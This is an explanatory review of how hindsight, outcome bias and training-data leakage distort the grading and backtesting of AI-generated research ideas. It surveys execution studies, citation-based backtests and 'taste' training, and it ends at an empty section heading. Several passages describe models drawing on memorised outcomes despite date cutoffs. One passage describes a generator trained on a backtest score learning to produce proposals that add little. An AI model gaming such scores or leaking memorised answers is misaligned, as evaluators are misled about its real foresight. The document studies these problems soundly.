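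Suppose a grader in 2026 reads 100 pairs of strong proposals from 2016 and is asked to use only what was known then. In 90 of the pairs, the grader picks the proposal that later drew more citations. NIH panels would have done so in about 54. The simplest explanation is that the grader remembers what happened. But the grader may have exceptional judgement, the pairs may have been unusually easy, or the grader may have learned since 2016 how to weigh such evidence, which would be a legitimate advantage. One way to check is to add pairs from 2016 whose outcomes the grader has never heard of. If the success rate on those falls towards 54%, the grader's advantage over the panels came mostly from memory.

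## Ratings of AI ideas before and after they are tested

Grant panels and conference reviewers are poor at predicting which good projects will stand out, and so are people who grade AI-generated ideas. A few studies now make it possible to compare graders' opinions of an idea before it was tried with the results of trying it.

### The first ratings

In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with text, wrote or reviewed research ideas. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, but judged the AI ideas slightly less feasible. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model more than two years old, so the scores are now more useful as evidence about graders than about AI.

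The reviewers scored these ideas before any results existed, so results could not have influenced the scores. But their comments show that they tended to assume the experiments would work and scored the resulting paper. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and called the idea publishable if the experiments succeeded. A score based on that assumption does not reflect how likely the idea was to succeed.

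In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), more than 100 research group leaders, in fields from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated how interesting they found thousands of AI-generated ideas. These ratings, also made before the ideas were tested, are even less like forecasts, because a scientist can find an idea fascinating and still expect it to fail.

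### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In 2025, Si and colleagues had other researchers carry out 43 ideas from the first study, 24 by the AI and 19 by people. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether the AI or a person had written it. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues checked every change. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 did not finish, but only one of them stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out.

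The 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project, and spent an average of 52.5 minutes per review. The table gives the average scores before and after the test, with each idea counted once.

| | AI ideas: before / after | Human ideas: before / after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 / 4.73 | 4.91 / 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 / 3.90 | 4.40 / 4.48 | 1.84 |
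| Effectiveness | 6.00 / 4.13 | 4.83 / 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 / 3.41 | 4.60 / 3.97 | 1.35 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on every measure, but the evidence that they ended up worse is weak. When each idea counts once, none of the differences after the test is significant, and the p-value for effectiveness is 0.27. Si and colleagues found significant differences on most measures when they treated all 181 reviews as independent, but that overstates the evidence because several reviews of the same project are not independent.

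The early scores also barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the test was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the idea with the higher first score would also score higher after the test in about 55% of pairs of AI ideas and 51% of pairs of human ideas. These estimates are rough, because a correlation of 0.17 across 24 ideas is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

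### Two explanations for the fall

Perhaps the 2024 reviewers overrated the AI ideas and the experiments exposed the mistake. The 2025 reviewers may instead, or also, have shown outcome bias by marking down everything else about the projects after reading disappointing results.

Several other explanations for the fall are unlikely. Reviewers did not know which ideas came from an AI, so open prejudice against AI can't explain it. If reviewers were harsher on finished papers than on proposals, the human ideas' scores should have fallen just as far, but their overall score fell by only 0.63 points and their other scores barely changed. The people who carried out the AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on average, but they do not seem to have done a worse job. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally and found their projects about equally faithful to the original plans.

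Selection is also an unlikely cause, because the 43 ideas' first novelty scores, 5.78 and 4.91, were close to the averages for the full 2024 study. If the ideas had received unusually high scores by chance in their first reviews, their scores would probably have dropped in any second round.

The effectiveness scores fit the explanation that the first reviewers were too optimistic. Si and colleagues told the second reviewers to base this score on the results, so the fall from 6.00 to 4.13 mostly measures how much the first reviewers overestimated the ideas' effectiveness, at least as judged from one person's attempt at each idea.

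Some separate evidence suggests that judging an idea from its text can mislead. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) used 26 pairs, each with an idea as its authors had carried it out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and being able to look up other papers did not prevent this. But nobody tested the rewrites, so some may have been better.

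The novelty scores are harder to explain. An idea's novelty depends on earlier work, not on whether the idea succeeds, yet the AI ideas lost about one point for novelty while the human ideas lost almost nothing. Outcome bias would produce this pattern, since the AI ideas did worse than reviewers had expected and the human ideas did about as well.

However, the reviewers may have had good reasons to lower the novelty scores. Reading the code may reveal that an impressive-sounding method is a small variation on an old one. The 2025 reviewers could also count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, including papers from the months after the ideas were written down. If similar work was published in those months more often for the AI ideas, the novelty scores of those ideas would have fallen without any bias.

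The reviewers' comments are also ambiguous evidence of hindsight bias. After the test, reviewers raised weaknesses that earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparisons and high computing costs. A careful reader could probably have seen some of these in the proposal. The Dutch supervisors who graded trainee doctors also found more faults when the patient got worse. But a poor result can fairly prompt someone to look at a plan again and find a real flaw.

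Some projects had also changed between the two ratings. One AI proposal, about adapting a model's language to different cultures, called for native speakers to rate the output, and an early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Researchers made the same kind of substitution in six AI projects and no human ones. Leaving those six out does not change the study's conclusions.

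To separate the two explanations, Si and colleagues would have needed another group of reviewers who read the same papers and code with the results removed, as in one version of Mahoney's manuscript. If that group had also given low novelty scores, closer inspection of the methods would explain the fall, but if its scores had stayed near the 2024 level, the results would be the likely cause. Without such a group, the lower novelty scores are only a hint that outcome bias affects the grading of AI ideas.

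### Scores can change without any news

Comparing ratings from two dates assumes that graders would have repeated their first scores if they had learned nothing new. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this assumption with researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each participant rated seven ideas in each of two surveys, typically about three and a half weeks apart. Six ideas in each survey came from an AI. The seventh, a control idea taken from a recent paper in the participant's field, was the same both times. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

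In the first version of the study, with 57 researchers and 7,182 ratings, the control idea's overall score rose by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.005). In a later version, with 63 researchers and 7,938 ratings, it rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). So it is uncertain whether scores rise on average.

The study gives clearer evidence that individual graders are inconsistent. According to the first version, one person's score would have to change by about 3.1 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. The importance that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly in either version.

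Graders often change their scores without learning the outcome, and these changes are easy to mistake for hindsight bias. Suppose a group gives a proposal an average of 5.0, learns a month later that it succeeded, and then gives it 6.0. If the group would have raised its score by half a point anyway, the outcome accounts for only half of the increase. If the group's standards became stricter during that month, the change could hide a real effect of hindsight. A two-point increase from a single grader after hearing a result is not evidence of bias on its own, because people often change their scores that much without any news.

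A field's standards can change over ten years. A grader in 2026 is used to far more computing power than a grader in 2016 was, and may worry less about how much the attention mechanism needs. The 2026 grader could therefore give the attention-only translation model a higher score even without knowing that it succeeded. That score would still misjudge the idea's quality at the time it was proposed, but hiding the outcome would not correct the error.

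Zhang and colleagues also show how a change in rating standards can look like an improvement in the ideas. Between the surveys, they adjusted a model grader to match each group of human ratings from the first survey, then used it to choose AI ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged control idea had gained 0.44 points over the same period. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control idea, the improvement disappeared (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

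The same subtraction could help measure hindsight, by comparing proposals whose outcomes graders have learned with proposals they have heard nothing about. The control ideas at Duke may not meet that condition, because they came from published papers that participants could have come across between the surveys. If they did, part of the rise may itself have been hindsight, and subtracting it would remove some of the effect being measured.

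Using published ideas also made the comparison between human and AI ideas less fair. The control ideas scored much higher than the AI ideas, but they had already been tested. Li and Chen point out that a published idea is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise their ideas as results come in. A grader who doesn't know the results may therefore still be reading an idea that was revised in response to them.

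Changing standards probably don't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell in the execution study. The AI ideas lost almost two points overall, while the control idea at Duke gained about half a point. The same pool of reviewers scored the human ideas, and those scores fell much less.

### Agreement among safety researchers

Baig and colleagues tried to make ratings of untested proposals more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated them. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, scored them alone and stated their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's discussion.

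Discussion alone did not improve agreement with the other pair, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Before the discussion, agreement for strongly confident preferences was 59%.

The 92 pairs of proposals in TASTE also had to have a gap of at least two points between the two proposals on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. These figures describe cases where somebody saw a clear winner. For an ordinary pair, graders agree about as often as they would by guessing.

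Recordings of the discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of progress. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

Learning the results would settle many of the disagreements about facts, so graders who know how old proposals turned out might agree with one another much more than these researchers did. They could agree because they remember the same results, so their agreement would not show that they were better judges.

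The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this gave them the resources to form a considered opinion.

The proposals were new, so the researchers' preferences are free of hindsight, but those preferences have not been checked against experimental results. This makes the models' test scores hard to interpret. The best model matched 60% of the preferences in August 2026. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The models may be poor judges of safety research, but experiments might also contradict some of the researchers' preferences.

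### How much experts and models can foresee

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) checked forecasts against actual results in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Forecasters read a description of each method without the results and predicted which one had done better on more of the tests in the paper.

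The team recruited 25 experts, five for each of five NLP topics, who spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The experts also said whether they had already read about the methods, and the team discarded three answers from experts who had read about both. The table compares the experts with a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a paper search.

| Forecaster | Material | Correct |
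|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 NLP pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Trained model with paper search | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Trained model with paper search | All 1,585 test pairs | 77% |
| Trained model with paper search | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The experts' majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, about what coin flips would produce. The best experts' 60% is not good evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people per topic had flipped coins on nine pairs each, the best in each topic would have scored about 69% on average. Picking the best forecaster after the results are known creates the same problem as picking one successful proposal from a large batch.

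Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% or so expected if five people flipped coins. The chance rate is this high because each person's vote helps decide the majority. The judgments the experts agreed on were no more accurate than guessing.

The model got only seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did, too few to be sure that it was better. Its 77% accuracy on the full test is much stronger evidence that it could predict results. Wen and colleagues also counted the model's prediction as wrong unless it gave the same answer when the two methods appeared in the opposite order, a condition the experts did not have to meet.

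The model may have learned about published papers as well as about research. Papers usually present a new method that beats older ones, so a forecaster could do well by spotting which method the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues tested for this shortcut and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won. The 35 unpublished ideas are a better check because nobody had selected them for success. Researchers had carried them out, and they apparently came from the same project as the execution study. The model's 63.6% accuracy on these ideas suggests that it had some real foresight, but less than the 77% implies.

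The model searched only papers from before June 2024, so at least some of the information needed to predict the winners was already available. Yet experts in the same topics could not use it in the time they had. A grader who looks back and says that the evidence pointed to the winner may be right, but a competent researcher at the time might still have missed it. An AI that ranked the two methods wrongly would have made the same mistake as the experts on about half of the pairs.

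Newer models are better at some research decisions. The best model in the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could see the result of each experiment before choosing the next one, so its score does not measure how well it would predict an outcome from a proposal alone. But as models improve, they may also find evidence in old papers that neither the original researchers nor today's graders noticed, which could show that a direction was more foreseeable than anyone thought.

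### No experiment has varied what graders know

No published experiment appears to have randomly chosen which graders to tell how AI-proposed research directions turned out. The execution study comes close, but its later reviewers saw finished papers and code as well as results, so it can't isolate the effect of knowing the results.

Hall and Myers asked graders to judge as if nobody knew the answers. They found that the newest models designed better studies than those in James Snyder's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Some of Snyder's questions have had decades to influence political science, which could have made them look better than they did at the start. Hall and Myers could not measure this effect because they had no comparison group of graders who knew the work well.

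The claim that knowing outcomes biases people who grade AI ideas therefore rests on evidence from other fields. The evidence for hindsight bias comes from Fischhoff's experiments and those that followed, and the evidence for outcome bias comes mainly from medical cases. Mahoney's and Emerson's studies of peer review are the closest match, since experts in those studies were grading research methods. Grading an AI's experiment plan is much the same job, so the bias probably affects those graders too, even though a machine wrote the plan.

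The size of the effect is much less certain. It could be smaller because graders may feel less need to praise or blame an AI than a doctor, or larger because proposals are harder to judge than a clear-cut medical case. Inconsistent scores would make the effect hard to measure. If graders are as inconsistent as those in the first version of the Duke study, and each rates one proposal twice, a randomised experiment would need roughly 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect.

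## Using later publications as the answer key

Researchers who distrust graders' opinions can check proposals against what scientists later published. This method is called backtesting, a term from finance, where analysts test a trading strategy on past prices.

When later publications serve as the answer key, graders don't have to guess whether a direction will succeed, because researchers have already decided whether to take it up. The method relies on later uptake to measure earlier quality, but the two don't always match. Researchers may ignore a good direction because the instrument it needs isn't ready, or crowd into a weak one because the topic is fashionable. A backtest most directly measures how well an AI anticipated other people's choices.

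### How HindSight scores an idea

In HindSight, Jiang's backtest with a June 2023 cutoff, much depends on the scoring rule. The answer key holds 27,589 papers on ten AI topics, published up to December 2025. A program turns each idea, and each paper's title and abstract, into a list of numbers representing its content, then compares the lists. A paper matches an idea if it is among the 20 most similar papers and has a similarity of at least 0.96. With this program, similarities between AI texts mostly fall between 0.91 and 0.98, so small differences decide what counts as a match.

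Each matching paper has an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × normalised citations + 0.4 × top venue

Normalised citations run from 0 for the least-cited paper in the answer key to 1 for the most cited. Top venue is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. The idea receives the impact score of its best match.

Suppose an idea matches two papers. One has normalised citations of 0.5 and appeared at a top conference, so its impact is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The other has normalised citations of 0.1 and appeared elsewhere, so its impact is 0.06. The idea scores 0.7, the higher of the two. A second idea whose closest paper has a similarity of 0.955 has no match and scores 0, however good the plan was.

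The formula weights the venue heavily. A paper from outside the top conferences needs normalised citations above 0.67 to outscore an uncited paper from inside them, and few papers come that close to the most-cited one. The median idea from the better of Jiang's two systems scored 0.403, which is probably 0.4 for the venue and almost nothing for citations. For a typical matched idea, HindSight may mainly record that conference reviewers accepted a similar paper. Reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept, as the NeurIPS experiment showed, so the answer key contains some of the human disagreement that backtesting is supposed to avoid.

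Jiang compared two systems built on Llama-3.3-70B. One read a starting paper and looked up related work from before the cutoff, while the other received only a topic name. Each wrote 100 ideas. The first system averaged 0.297 and the second 0.119, but a model grader rated them almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

Most of the gap between the systems' scores comes from how often their ideas matched any later publication, which was 81% of the time for the first system and 42% for the second. Among ideas with a match, the average scores were closer, at about 0.37 and 0.28. The first system's ideas also had more matches each, 9.0 on average against 3.3. Because only the best match counts, an idea in a crowded research area has more chances at a high score.

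The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. The first system's average was 1.1 times the second's at a threshold of 0.93, and 3.8 times at 0.965. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two systems well. The first system led across the whole range, so its lead is more reliable than the ratio of 2.5 at 0.96.

### Why unusual ideas score lower

Among the first system's ideas, those that the model grader considered more novel tended to get lower HindSight scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. For example, the grader gave 8.0 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, which matched no paper and which Jiang considers too broad to publish.

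But HindSight measures closeness to published work, so it would tend to produce a negative correlation between novelty and score even if the novel ideas were just as good. Suppose 100 ideas are equally good, 50 of them conventional and 50 unusual. Suppose also that 46 of the conventional ideas match published work, compared with 35 of the unusual ones, because more researchers work on conventional ideas. The overall match rate is then 81%, the same as for Jiang's first system. If every match gets the same score, the correlation between unusualness and score is −0.28, almost exactly what Jiang found.

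The real novel ideas may still have been worse, but the correlation can't show that. The model grader also dates from 2025, so it may have been trained on some of the later papers, which would have made the matching ideas familiar to it. The correlation for the second system's ideas was weaker, at −0.14, and not statistically significant.

Jiang acknowledges that HindSight may undervalue revolutionary ideas but calls this an acceptable trade-off, because the test still measures how well a system anticipates real research trends. That is a fair defence if a laboratory wants to know whether its AI can predict where a field is heading, but it is weaker support for Jiang's suggestion that developers could use the score as a target when improving their systems. An AI trained to raise its score would learn to make proposals that add little, because researchers were about to do that work anyway.

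The same problem arises in the example from 2016. An AI that proposed the attention-only translation model would get an excellent score in this kind of backtest. One that proposed the external-memory model would score well only if someone had published similar work in a prominent place. The scores would correctly reflect which direction researchers took up, but they would not measure whether the second proposal had been a good bet.

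### When the generator has read the answers

The cutoff date in HindSight restricts which papers a system can look up, but the model can also draw on papers in its training data. Jiang and *Test of Time* (2025) both give December 2023 as Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge cutoff. Jiang calls the six months after June 2023 a safety margin, but the training data would have to end before the answer key begins to exclude the answers. It may instead include papers from the first 6 of the answer key's 30 months.

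Those six months may matter disproportionately, since the earliest papers have had the longest to collect citations. Jiang's main example of a success is an idea for a "multimodal adapter framework" to control image generators. It matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations, at a similarity of 0.977. IP-Adapter may fall in the six-month gap, in which case the model could have reproduced the idea from its training data rather than predicted it.

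Both of Jiang's systems used the same model, so both could benefit from this leakage. But reading related papers might have helped the first system recall more. Jiang could check by scoring the ideas again using only papers from January 2024 onwards.

*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, cites evidence that models still use later knowledge even when told to respect an earlier date. It therefore uses only papers first released after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models it tests. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting research, likewise holds that the papers to be forecast must come after the model's training data, and notes that many existing tests do not meet this condition.

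Asking models whether they recognise the later papers is a weaker check for leakage. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that generates research ideas, asked each of five models whether it recognised ten papers from the answer key, and none recognised any. The paper acknowledges that this cannot rule out leakage, because a model could remember a method without recognising the paper's title.

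Another common check compares a model's scores on outcomes from before and after the end of its training data. A better score on the earlier outcomes is taken as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five leading models, using only forecasting questions settled after each model's training ended. The models could not have memorised any answers, yet four of the five still did better on the questions settled earlier. This is because a model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff, and that information becomes outdated.

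The check can also miss leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate memory from skill and recent knowledge, so equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) gives an example in which models forecast whether cancer trials would be completed. A comparison of older and newer trials suggested that the models were not relying on memorisation, even though every trial had reached its main completion date before Claude's training ended, and all but one had done so before GPT-5.5's training ended.

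Zhong and colleagues checked one of the models they compared, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for leakage by splitting the 2026 papers at March, when its training data end. They used the human papers in each half as the standard of comparison. On this measure, the model's ideas matched the earlier half better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. This is mildly reassuring, though by Zhang and Stadie's argument an even result can't rule out leakage.

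Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose a model without leakage would give a direction a 20% chance of success, and the direction then succeeds. The squared error, a common score for such forecasts, is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls by three quarters, to (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error.

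If the model would have assigned a 90% probability without leakage, its error was only 0.01 and memory could hardly improve it. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis, leakage therefore inflates scores most for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered heavily. The transformer's success was one such outcome. Memory is most likely to be helping in the cases that make an AI look most far-sighted.

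### Mao's questions about distant planets

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, uses backtesting to judge research questions rather than proposed methods. In the first test, an AI system produced ten questions from 2,512 papers on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, all available by the end of 2020. Mao then locked the questions against editing, and a program found the eight most similar abstracts for each one among 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026.

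A model grader read those abstracts and gave each question two labels, which a person then checked. The first label records whether later papers answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or did not address it. The second records whether later work supported, weakened or refuted the question's premise, or left it as plausible as before. Questions with no disputed premise get "not applicable" for the second label.

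Two labels can record results that a single scale from success to failure could not easily express, as with the planet HD 209458 b. A 2017 study had found far less water in its atmosphere than a composition like the Sun's would imply. The frozen question was whether the shortage was real or a product of how researchers had analysed the data. By 2025, three independent analyses had found a normal amount of water. The question therefore counts as answered and its premise as refuted, which Mao treats as a success because the question had pointed to a mistake in the literature.

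However, this success may owe something to hindsight. The system's original question assumed that the water shortage was real. Editors rewrote it before the freeze to ask whether it was, and Mao says the later refutation could be recorded only because of this change. Mao reports in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) that editors merged two of the system's eleven original questions and rewrote three in all. Mao has published a log of the edits and maintains that the rewording did not give away the answer. But the editors could have known about the later analyses, and Mao accepts that a test on past literature cannot fully rule out their influence.

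Later papers answered two of the ten questions, partly addressed seven, and raised the last without resolving it. Mao counts all three outcomes as "engagement," so later papers engaged with all ten. To judge how impressive that was, Mao needed to know how often later papers engage with questions that nobody chose carefully.

### Engagement rewards broad questions

Mao next tested simpler ways of generating questions, checking the questions against a larger set of 5,754 later papers. The cutoff was still the end of 2020, and each method in the table produced 125 questions. A model grader assigned these labels, and no human checked them.

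| How the questions were produced | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to randomly chosen papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Template applied to highly cited papers | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Model asked directly for valuable questions | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Template applied to pairs of conflicting papers | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Model putting the same conflicts into words | 74% | 39% | 13% |

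The random questions asked whether a paper's main result would hold up, and later papers engaged with 73% of them. So an engagement rate of 80% or 90% in a busy field is much less impressive than it sounds.

Later papers engaged with 96% of the directly prompted model's questions, the highest rate, but answered them only slightly more often than the random questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Just 5% of the model's questions named a specific planet or other object, compared with at least 95% of the questions based on conflicting papers. Researchers will publish something relevant to a general question about what shapes planetary atmospheres in any year, but no single paper will settle it.

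The model grader was also too generous, giving some questions credit for unrelated work. When Mao gave it papers retrieved for a different question, it still reported engagement for 18 of 90 questions (20%). It reported engagement for 74% with the right papers, so it could tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but not reliably.

Broad wording causes similar trouble in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In this test, a model reads recent papers on a machine-learning topic and makes up to five forecasts of coming research. Across 624 combinations of topic and cutoff date, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one forecast come true 95% of the time when it worked from a summary of the recent papers, compared with 76% for the larger GPT-4.1 using the same method. The small model's forecasts were also broader, and Li and colleagues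 could not determine how much of its advantage came from that.

Their answer key covers only the three to four months after each cutoff. Many of the matching papers must describe projects that were already under way, so a forecaster could do well by noticing what people had started.

Vague ideas did badly in HindSight, where they were too abstract to resemble any particular paper, but broad questions did well with Mao's grader. The same proposals can therefore gain or lose from being vague, depending on how the backtest defines a match.

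### Hindsight in the comparison group

Later knowledge can also enter through the choice of source papers. Mao selected the highly cited papers in the table using citation counts downloaded years after the cutoff. These counts included citations from after 2020, so the method started with papers that later researchers had found important or controversial. Mao acknowledges that this gives the method an unfair advantage, which using citation counts from 2020 would remove. Checking the source papers' dates would not reveal the problem, because the papers themselves were all old enough.

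The same water result on HD 209458 b was one of the method's four refuted premises. Asking whether a famous result is right will sometimes catch a mistake, and later citation counts make famous results easier to find.

Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024 to check for leakage through the model's memory. The directly prompted model's training data end in June 2024, so they could include the answers for the first three cutoffs but not for the last. Later papers answered 14.7% of this model's questions for the first three cutoffs and 16.0% for the last. Mao concludes that memory did little to raise this rate.

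Zhang and Stadie consider this kind of comparison inconclusive. With 150 questions in one set and 50 in the other, the figures are also consistent with memory having added as much as about ten percentage points.

The template for conflicting papers uses no language model, so it cannot remember later publications. Mao emphasises that the template's questions were answered more often than the directly prompted model's (25% against 15%). But in the test with four cutoffs, the template did worse than the directly prompted model at three of them.

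Mao has better evidence for combining the two, using a program to find the conflicts and a model to put them into words. This method had the highest answer rate at all four cutoffs. For the 2024 cutoff, later papers answered 32% of its questions and refuted five premises, compared with 16% and none for the directly prompted model. But each method had only 50 questions at that cutoff, so the evidence that the advantage holds without leakage is still weak.

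### Two readers, different histories

Graders in a backtest can disagree about whether later publications "answered" a question or "partly addressed" it, even though the past should be easier to agree on than the future. Mao asked a non-expert and a professional annotation team to label 90 questions independently, without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the same label only 41% to 44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17.

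One of the annotators was not an expert, so two astronomers might agree more often. But the professional team agreed no better with the model grader when it was most confident. Two of the newest models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.60, but each reached only 0.21 with the professional team. A laboratory that checked one model grader against another would therefore have thought the labels far more reliable than the human readings suggest.

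Mao concludes that the labels are too loosely defined, and that nobody should quote a figure such as "39% answered" without saying who did the labelling. Comparisons between methods are safer if the same grader labels all of them. In a separate check, none of three model graders reversed Mao's main rankings, although some gave certain labels so rarely that the methods tied at zero.

### Teaching models taste from later success

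Some developers use the published record to train models as well as to test them. They call the ability to pick promising research "taste", and teach it by showing pairs or groups of papers to a model and telling it which ones did better. The model learns to give high scores to work that resembles past successes.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the paper with more citations. Their best model chose correctly for 83.1% of pairs published in 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs. They then used a smaller version as a judge to train an idea generator. The generator writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

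Three other language models compared the larger generator's ideas from before and after training, and their majority vote favored the trained version 81.5% of the time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas, so this result doesn't show whether they would succeed.

Chance differences in citations matter less here than when grading one proposal, because they should largely average out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. Lasting advantages, such as a fashionable topic or a well-known laboratory, would not average out. Tong and colleagues checked for some of these by matching papers on author, institution or topic, and found that training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. They accept that other citation biases may remain, and that a paper that becomes influential late may look like a failure in the training data.

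The judge also learned from the titles and abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results that a proposal doesn't yet have. Tong and colleagues found that their best judge picked the paper with the better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced conference submissions to a question, its motivation, a method and an experiment plan. A version of the judge then picked the submission with the better scores only 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. It did better on citations, at 60.6%, but agreed with experts on only 20% of 50 pairs that compared a human idea with an AI one.

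The two teams used different papers and paired them by different rules, so the missing results may not explain the whole drop. Xin and colleagues conclude that taste learned from one kind of success does not transfer reliably to others. A judge trained on citations may therefore be useful for predicting which finished papers will be popular but grade proposals poorly.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations because citations build up over years and reflect the prestige of journals and authors. They instead trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a paper, based on a short pitch with the methods and results removed. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of journal editors and board members and 25%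 for random guessing.

The answer key still reflects the results even when the pitch omits them, because the journals' reviewers had seen them. If reviewers favour studies with positive results, as several of the peer-review experiments suggest, the model will learn to favour questions that happened to produce such results. The editors in the comparison may also have missed the tier because they judged the pitches on their merits. Gong and colleagues describe the tier as a stand-in for quality.

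*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses a measure of success that depends less on popularity. Its models learn to predict which of two methods scored higher on a fixed benchmark, and the best model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Such predictions are useful before running an experiment, but benchmark scores don't measure whether the problem was worth solving, and the records contain only methods that somebody thought worth trying.

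### Predicting citations, awards and careers

Other tests use later success to examine a model's judgement without training it. Some measure citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, so that older papers do not win simply by having had more time. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, use a wider range of outcomes. They give a model a fixed collection of older evidence, cut off its internet access, and ask it to predict four kinds of result:

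- which of four papers from the same conference will collect the most citations
- whether a paper will receive an award or an ordinary acceptance
- what a professor will work on next, judging from earlier publications
- which score range an AI model will reach on a benchmark

In the citation and award tasks, the model reads each finished paper's title, abstract and author list, so these tasks measure how well it judges completed work rather than proposals. The citation counts date from late 2025, only months after the 2025 conferences, so they favour papers that attract attention quickly. Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because people can check the outcomes but not, directly, whether the more cited paper contained the better idea.

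The awards task also shows how hard leakage is to detect. Ye and colleagues compared predictions for papers from 2021 to 2024, which might have been in the models' training data, with predictions for papers from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 29.5%, as it would if memorization had helped. But GPT-5.2's rose from 3.5% to 28.7%, which memorization can't explain. The two sets of papers evidently differed in other ways, so Gemini's drop is only weak evidence of leakage.

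### Questions frozen for 2027 to 2030

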